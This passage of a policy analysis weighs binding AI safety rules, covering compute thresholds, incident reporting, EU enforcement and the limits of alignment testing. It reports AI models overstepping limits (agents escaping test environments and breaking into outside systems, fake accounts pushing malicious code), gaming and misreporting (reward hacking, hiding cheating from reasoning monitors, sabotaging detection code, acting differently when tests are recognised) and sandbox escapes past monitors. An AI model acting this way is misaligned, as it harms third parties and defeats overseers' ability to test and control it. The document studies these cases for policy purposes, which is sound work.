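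Legislators chose computation because developers can calculate it before they finish training, without arguing about what the model might do. A computation threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs, and for years models trained with more computation were reliably more capable. The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the American threshold was above any model known at the time, while the EU's was low enough to include GPT-4.

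Better training methods weaken the link between computation and capability. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued, the computation needed after t months to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 is

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

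After 27 months, at the start of 2026, the result is about 10^25. After three years it is about 4 × 10^24, which is below both California's line and the EU's line for systemic risk. The calculation is crude because Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, mostly in models much smaller than today's, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same curve.

Some of the erosion of the compute thresholds can be seen in particular models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP and came close to the leading American models on many tests. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model use more computation on each question after training, which the thresholds don't count.

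The leading developers' largest models will probably stay above the compute thresholds, because those companies keep spending more on training. The models that drop out of coverage are cheaper ones that match the frontier of a year or two earlier. LawAI goes further in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its accompanying proposals for California, predicting that models trained with less than 10^26 operations will surpass today's frontier in the near future. It proposes applying the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, whatever their size. That would close the gap for the leading developers but not for a smaller company that catches up cheaply.

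This kind of ageing resembles the 1971 limits on workplace chemicals more than the headlamp standard. Developers can still legally test models that fall below a threshold, so the law doesn't obstruct better practice, but it no longer requires anything of a growing number of capable models.

The EU can correct its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can change the figure without a new Act, and it can designate a model below the threshold if it thinks the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

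### What developers reported

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved about 1,200 agents, which are copies of models that act on their own through software, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI told the public and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

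It is doubtful that the Act required this report, although the report looks like a result of the law. LawAI explains that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" dates from a draft that covered finished products and did not yet mention models. The definition covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually read "property" as physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

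The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month, also took part. LawAI thinks their involvement is the likelier legal basis for the report. A future incident involving only internal models might fall outside the law.

OpenAI did not report at least one other incident. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is partly responsible. Economists describe this kind of compliance uncertainty, but here the company can resolve the doubt in its own favour by not reporting.

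California's duty is narrower still, covering four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53. Two of them, loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is catastrophic harm, meaning 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and LawAI thinks developers can't judge that risk with confidence. So an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company would often not count.

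A qualifying report needs only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether the model was in internal use and a short description. The state cannot demand a technical investigation. The law is in its first year, and after the summer's incidents the governor has already ordered officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI wants the state to be able to add new categories by regulation, arguing that nobody can predict which incidents will matter next.

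The number of reports companies have filed in California is not public. The state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary starting in January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised totals.

### Enforcement in Europe

For the first year, the duties on general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which are still its preferred approach. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information from developers, run its own tests on their models, order them to reduce risks, fine them, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

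The EU's AI Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act.

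OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer for incidents, including an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Office asked how the companies contain and monitor their models and how they use external evaluators. This is some evidence that binding powers add something to voluntary disclosure.

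The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that this covers models a developer is still testing. If courts agree, the Act will be weakest when a new model's abilities are least understood. Refusing to answer a request would be a separate offence, punishable by a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, as Lawfare notes.

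The public record so far consists of questions, as one would expect after four months. It is hard to predict whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model or fine a leading American company. Its capacity is limited, as only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The EU's retreat on the high-risk rules gives companies some reason to expect leniency, though the Commission started enforcing the general-purpose rules on schedule.

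### What companies did without a legal requirement

AI companies took some of the most demanding steps of 2026 themselves. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

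No law in force made the companies do this. SB 53 requires a developer only to disclose whether it used outside assessors, and the EU's code is voluntary. But Illinois had enacted an audit requirement in July, and the AI Office had been asking developers about external evaluation since the summer, so the companies may have been preparing early, as asbestos manufacturers did. The summer's break-ins also embarrassed both companies in front of customers and politicians, which could explain the agreements on its own.

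OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is a clearer case of self-restraint. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

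No regulator had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back. SB 53 could have mattered indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing a model that OpenAI's framework ruled out would have been illegal. But OpenAI set that standard itself, and SB 53 would have let it set a weaker one. The episode shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release after a bad test result, but not whether OpenAI would do so again if a rival were about to overtake it, which is when a binding rule would matter most.

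Counting the safety frameworks published since January 2026 would likewise overstate SB 53's effect, because the leading developers had already published theirs voluntarily. A better test would be whether companies that had ignored the voluntary commitments began to publish them, or whether developers stopped weakening their frameworks once the law made them justify changes in public.

Research on AI companies offers little evidence of how laws have changed their behavior. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how practitioners handle fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but many staff still lacked training and support from their employers. Deng and colleagues advise governments to use the prospect of a law to encourage companies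 to build their capacity for this work early. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees can report that a coming law persuaded their managers to hire someone, but they can't know what the company would have done without it.

There is also no comparison group among frontier developers, because the same laws, incidents and public pressure reached the leading American developers in the same months. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. When it does, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Comparing the two may at least show whether a shorter deadline leads to more reports.

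## Whether alignment can yet be measured well enough to mandate

Regulators could enforce the exhaust limits because an ordinary engine runs the same way on a test bench as on the road. Volkswagen had to write special software to make its diesels run differently. A binding alignment requirement would need a comparable test. It would have to predict how a model acts in real use, stay informative for longer than a government takes to write a rule around it, and not let developers pass by working on the test alone. Among existing AI tests, those for dangerous capabilities come closest to meeting these conditions, and those for alignment are the furthest from meeting them.

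### What evaluators can measure now

Dangerous capabilities are the easiest to test because success is hard to fake. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into networks of that kind. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that it can't, since the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time.

Developers use these tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they define the thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". People can disagree about how many is "many". Anthropic has similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use directly, Anthropic judged that the model could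 meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Outside assessments also involve judgement. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 partly through a questionnaire and an interview, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

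Tests of resistance to misuse produce figures more like a car's exhaust reading. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker needs only one attempt to work. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 59%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and companies also block suspicious accounts.

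The time a skilled attacker needs may be a better measure. Laboratories have long rated burglar-resistant safes this way. The time expert testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

Evaluators can also count how often a model misbehaves in a specified way. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this task could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

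Counting incidents in logs is harder, because the total depends on where the developer looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Most companies could not search nearly as well, but Anthropic relied on a model from the same family to judge the evidence.

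Companies already act on the results of alignment evaluations. OpenAI, for example, put GPT-6 Astra through one that could have blocked its use inside the company. These tests cover misbehaviour that somebody thought to look for, but alignment also includes what a model will do in situations nobody anticipated, which no score measures.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

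A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so the 96% figure is an upper limit on the problem. Anthropic has tried to measure the actual effect more closely. An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

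On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a fair complaint, and it matters a lot for regulation. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate *b* the rest of the time. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

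(1 − *a*) × *b*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.5%, and the model will pass a legal limit of 1%. If it recognises none, they will measure 5%, and it will fail. A regulator who sees only the 0.5% can't tell the first case from a model that misbehaves in 0.5% of runs whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

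In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. The rate of covert actions in one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also referred to being in a test more often, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising the test, but nobody knows how much.

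A model that believes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its logs, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model may attack a target it believes is imaginary more readily than it would attack a real company.

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. In one AISI run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. But the two organisations disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If they can't settle this question for a case they both investigated closely, a regulator with less access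 would struggle to do so for a routine approval.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by removing inconsistencies in the simulated data that give the test away. Developers can also train models to act the same way whether or not they suspect a test, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. If that training worked, a model's suspicion would not affect its test results. But to check that it had worked, evaluators would still need to know how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

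### Tests that last a few months

AISI's practice networks, called cyber ranges, show how quickly a test can stop being useful. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also solved a range simulating an industrial control system, which no model had done before (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

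AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

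The models had some advantages. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the developers' cyber safeguards were off and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. No defenders were watching the network. Even so, a range that took five months to build went from impossible to routine within one generation of models, and it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones.

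Governments write rules slowly, as the wait for adaptive headlamps showed. A law that named Zero Energy as its test would have been out of date before it took effect.

This is less damaging than it sounds for a rule about dangerous capability. A model that solves the range has shown that it is dangerous enough to need precautions, and that finding remains valid. But evaluators can no longer warn that the next threshold is close. It is also easier to refresh a test than to invent one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A law could therefore require a procedure for renewing the test without specifying the test itself.

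Ageing is a worse problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. A model scores too high on an old capability test, which makes evaluators more cautious. An old behavioural test makes a model look too safe, because descriptions of its scenarios spread online and into training data, and a model that has learned a scenario may give the right answer without being any safer.

Running the most realistic tests is risky. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after the Mythos 5 incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests. A law that required a government evaluation before every release would have needed a rule for releases during that pause.

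### Training against the score

Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. METR reported in June 2025 that o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes changed the timing software so that the program only appeared fast.

An alignment test measures something useful only as long as nobody trains the model to pass it, and a legal pass mark would give every developer a reason to do so. Forced password changes had a similar flaw, because users could comply by making trivial edits to their old passwords.

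Two experiments suggest how mandating a measure of alignment could go wrong. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could run. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning. A second model that monitored this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, so the monitor flagged less of the cheating.

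Anthropic researchers published the second experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, so a regulator who tested only conversations would have missed this.

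The researchers deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary development. They also found that telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Research can therefore reduce gaming, although a developer would have to look for it first.

A developer can pass a test by luck without training on it. Suppose the test is 100 runs with no misbehaviour allowed, and a model misbehaves in 2% of runs on average. It will pass about 13% of the time. A developer that makes ten slightly different versions, all equally bad, and submits them one at a time until one passes will succeed about 76% of the time. Regulators could limit this by counting every attempt and retesting models after release, as the EPA did with cars already on the road.

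### Reading a model's reasoning and its internal activity

If tests before release are unreliable, regulators could rely more on watching models in use. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning (its chain of thought). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The institute had expected this, and in May it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews about how oversight might degrade. The technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

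AISI considers monitoring useful but warns in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) that the limits of many techniques are "poorly understood". 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in AISI's tests. AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

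Researchers can instead examine the numbers inside the network while it runs, a field called interpretability. This would help with evaluation awareness, because a model's internal activity may reveal that it has recognised a test when its written reasoning doesn't. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and now concentrates on safety work expected to produce results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models partly with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A legal limit would need more reliable measurements, since a company could challenge any penalty by disputing them.

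### One requirement written three ways

A government that wants AI agents to stay within the tasks their users have authorised could write the requirement in any of these forms.

| Form | Text of the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Prescriptive requirement | The developer must run a second model that reads every agent's written reasoning and stops unauthorised actions. |
| Performance standard | In a test that the regulator chooses, an agent may take an unauthorised action in no more than 1 in 1,000 runs. |
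| Duty to argue the case for safety | Before release, the developer must give the regulator a written argument, with evidence, that its agents are unlikely to cause serious harm by exceeding their instructions. The regulator may reject it. |

The prescriptive version is easy to enforce, since an inspector can check that the monitor exists. It would probably do some good today, because models still write down much of their reasoning. But a developer would still comply if its next model did most of its reasoning without writing it down, or if the developer set the monitor to rarely raise an alarm. The rule rewards research on cheaper and faster monitors. A developer that found a better way to read internal activity would gain nothing under the rule, because it would still have to run the old monitor. If the developer used the monitor's alarms in training, it could even teach the model to hide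 its reasoning, as in the OpenAI experiment.

Frontier developers can afford enough runs to test a model against the performance standard. If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a *p* of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs, so a developer that saw no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs could be fairly confident that its model met the limit. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the test would cost about $500,000.

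A developer could still meet the limit without making its agents safer if the model recognised the test, or if the company had trained it on similar scenarios. Refusals could also lower the measured escape rate. In AISI's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% escape rate excludes those, so undetected escapes were at most about 16% of all runs. A company could reduce that figure further by making the model refuse anything that resembles a test, but the model would be just as capable of escaping when it did try. So the standard would reward real alignment research and superficial training about equally, unless the regulator kept its scenarios secret, renewed them often and decided in advance how to count refusals.

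The third form is a management-based requirement with a licence attached, under which the applicant must argue that its system is acceptably safe. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to submit one since the 1990s. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a voluntary example. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

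A developer could satisfy this duty by writing a better argument about the same model, and the reviewer sees the evidence that the company chose to collect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped to fund, argues that regulation usually assumes a firm can foresee and control the risks it creates, and that autonomous agents weaken both assumptions. An honest company could therefore submit an argument that omits the risk that matters. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations, so in that case the harm came before the revised argument.

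The duty would, however, reward research that the other two forms neglect. A competent reviewer could ask how much the model's behaviour changes when a prompt looks like a test, and the developer would have to run an experiment to answer. The reviewer could also ask whether the company's tests would catch a misbehaving model. Developers can find out by deliberately training a model to misbehave and checking whether their auditors notice. Under a fixed score, neither experiment would help a company comply. If the reviewer were unskilled, though, the duty would mainly benefit people who write persuasive documents.

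### Whether a mandate would create the measurements

Supporters of regulation can reply that regulators should not wait for good measurements, because firms and laboratories develop instruments when a rule makes them valuable. The workplace limit on ethylene oxide and California's rules on emission sensors both had this effect.

AI clearly needs a push toward better safety measurement. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the available methods, and found that governments were requiring evaluations that nobody knew how to do comprehensively and reliably. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but for many risks no evaluations existed at the time. Two years later, *Flying blind into the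 AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) still describes an urgent need for better tools to measure safety.

There is some evidence that the AI Act has created demand for outside evaluation. In 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing the most serious risks, including loss of control. Its requests for information this year asked companies how they use external evaluators. Both are direct results of the law, but neither has yet produced a measurement method that developers or regulators have adopted. The Act's technical standards are the nearest thing to an experiment, and their lateness is discouraging.

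Most of the progress so far has had causes other than mandates. Governments paid for some of it, as the EPA paid for prototype scrubbers. AISI builds its ranges with public money, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work that could later inform formal standards, though the institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Incidents prompted further progress. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after it discovered break-ins, and Lindsey gives the need to investigate such behaviour as one reason the interpretability team changed direction. The companies gave embedded assessors access, though no law in force required it.

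None of this disproves the reply, because no government has yet tried a binding alignment requirement strong enough to test it. The ethylene oxide case also differs from alignment in a way that favours caution. The chemists knew what they were trying to detect, and a better detector could only bring them closer to the true concentration. With alignment, the developer's response to the measurement can change what evaluators are measuring. A mandate that rewarded only good scores could leave regulators with scores that improve every year but become less informative. Rewarding the discovery of faults in the tests would encourage useful research.

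## Arguments over binding AI requirements, and the conditions that decide them

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Besides the shutdown duty, the bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. Companies, researchers and members of Congress sent letters for and against it before Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. The letters contain most of the arguments that people now make about federal bills, although several of the writers have since moved toward supporting regulation.

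### Why binding rules might stall safety research

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and any time they spend on paperwork is time they can't spend on research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls the risk that early laws would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the main dangers. Politicians tend to make the argument on behalf of smaller firms. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, wants these firms to build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

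The federal proposals mostly spare small firms. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit only if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. For large developers, the added work depends on what they already do. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish frameworks and test results, so a law requiring them would mostly add legal review. A developer that had neglected testing would have to hire or reassign evaluators, probably taking some from research for the first year or two. After that, the demand should draw more people into the field. Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many staff hours they spend complying with SB 53.

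Early rules may also lock in tests that turn out to be poor. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow the state's power to enforce SB 1047 before any harm had occurred, arguing that in such a young field the state could easily be wrong about which precautions work. The next month, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, objected that the bill relied on federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The cyber range that lasted only one generation of models suggests that the worry about tests was justified. But SB 1047 left the choice of tests largely to the developer and, in its final form, asked for reasonable care, so the objection applies better to a law that names a testing protocol.

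Outside researchers who study alignment need access to models, either through the developer or by downloading the weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt open models and university research, because developers who might be held responsible for what others did with their models would stop releasing them. Li had founded a startup whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Her concern is still valid, since most interpretability work needs the weights. Legislators partly addressed it by limiting the bill's shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls.

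Companies already restrict access to their strongest models without any law requiring it, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. A rule could widen access. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that every covered developer let an outside evaluator examine its most capable models, and that the evaluator remain generally free to publish its findings. University researchers would gain less, because the proposal covers only qualified evaluators.

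OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Leaving the state would not have helped developers much, since the bill also covered those elsewhere that did business in California. In September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect in California, Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that many of the companies and their workers are in the state. But SB 53 is too mild for this to show much about whether stricter rules would drive them out.

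The argument is stronger between countries. An American rule doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory that sells elsewhere, and if the rule slowed American developers, more of the world might use models with less safety work behind them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement on this problem, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The signatories evidently don't think all restraint would hand the lead to a rival, but they didn't ask the United States to act alone.

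The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to most new AI mandates whatever their design. Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy there, has argued that existing law already covers many of the harms people fear and that heavy regulation favours large firms, which can afford compliance staff. The attack on Hugging Face challenges her claim about existing law, because American computer crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins and nobody at OpenAI intended one.

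Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has drafted a statute that would replace state rules on model design with a single federal framework. Its findings include the claim that a patchwork of state rules "fragments safety practices". State rules would have that effect if they required different tests for the same risk, because evaluators would repeat work without learning more. So far the state laws are similar enough that one framework can largely serve for all of them.

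### Why they might speed it up

A developer that delays a release for more testing bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with rivals and people who never use the product. In August 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation." More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies backed the bill in September, though some had much to lose because it would have bound their employers.

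Two years later the demands are stricter. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), some twenty organisations asked Senate leaders for compulsory independent audits and mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which have no obvious stake in the AI business. Another signatory, FAR.AI, tests AI models and could win work from compulsory audits.

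Companies reply that they already invest heavily in alignment, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. But *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom believed the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", though this is one side of a dispute. Both episodes fit the view that companies invest in the safety that customers notice and underinvest in protecting everyone else. If that is right, a mandate would add most in areas such as containing agents during internal tests, where failures would harm people who aren't customers.

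Mandates could also create a market for evaluators. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and a firm will not train auditors if it may never have clients for them. The federal government has already begun to push for outside audits without a new law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

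Demand for audits doesn't guarantee good ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that, without standards for auditors, they will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes this as a criticism of one draft bill, but it applies to any mandate that lets the developer pick the auditor and the regulator accept any audit it receives.

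Supporters also expect mandatory reports to spread knowledge, since different companies' test environments often have the same flaws. This works only if the reports reach the right people. Under Anthropic's framework, companies would send incident reports to the government, which would share them with federal agencies and national laboratories. The reports would be exempt from public records law. Secrecy makes companies more candid, but safety researchers at rival companies would learn nothing from a report unless the agency passed on the lesson.

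### How the companies' positions have moved

Anthropic has moved furthest toward supporting binding requirements. After California's legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while admitting uncertainty. In September 2025 the company endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". By June 2026 Amodei wanted rules modelled on those for aviation. A qualified third party would test the largest models for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

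Amodei explains the change by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, whereas Claude Mythos Preview has since made the cyber risk plain. This explanation is convincing for cyberattacks, and perhaps for biological weapons, but less so for loss of control, because a model that recognises a test can still look safer than it is. Aviation inspectors, by contrast, can compare an aircraft with standards that engineers developed over decades of crashes and flight tests.

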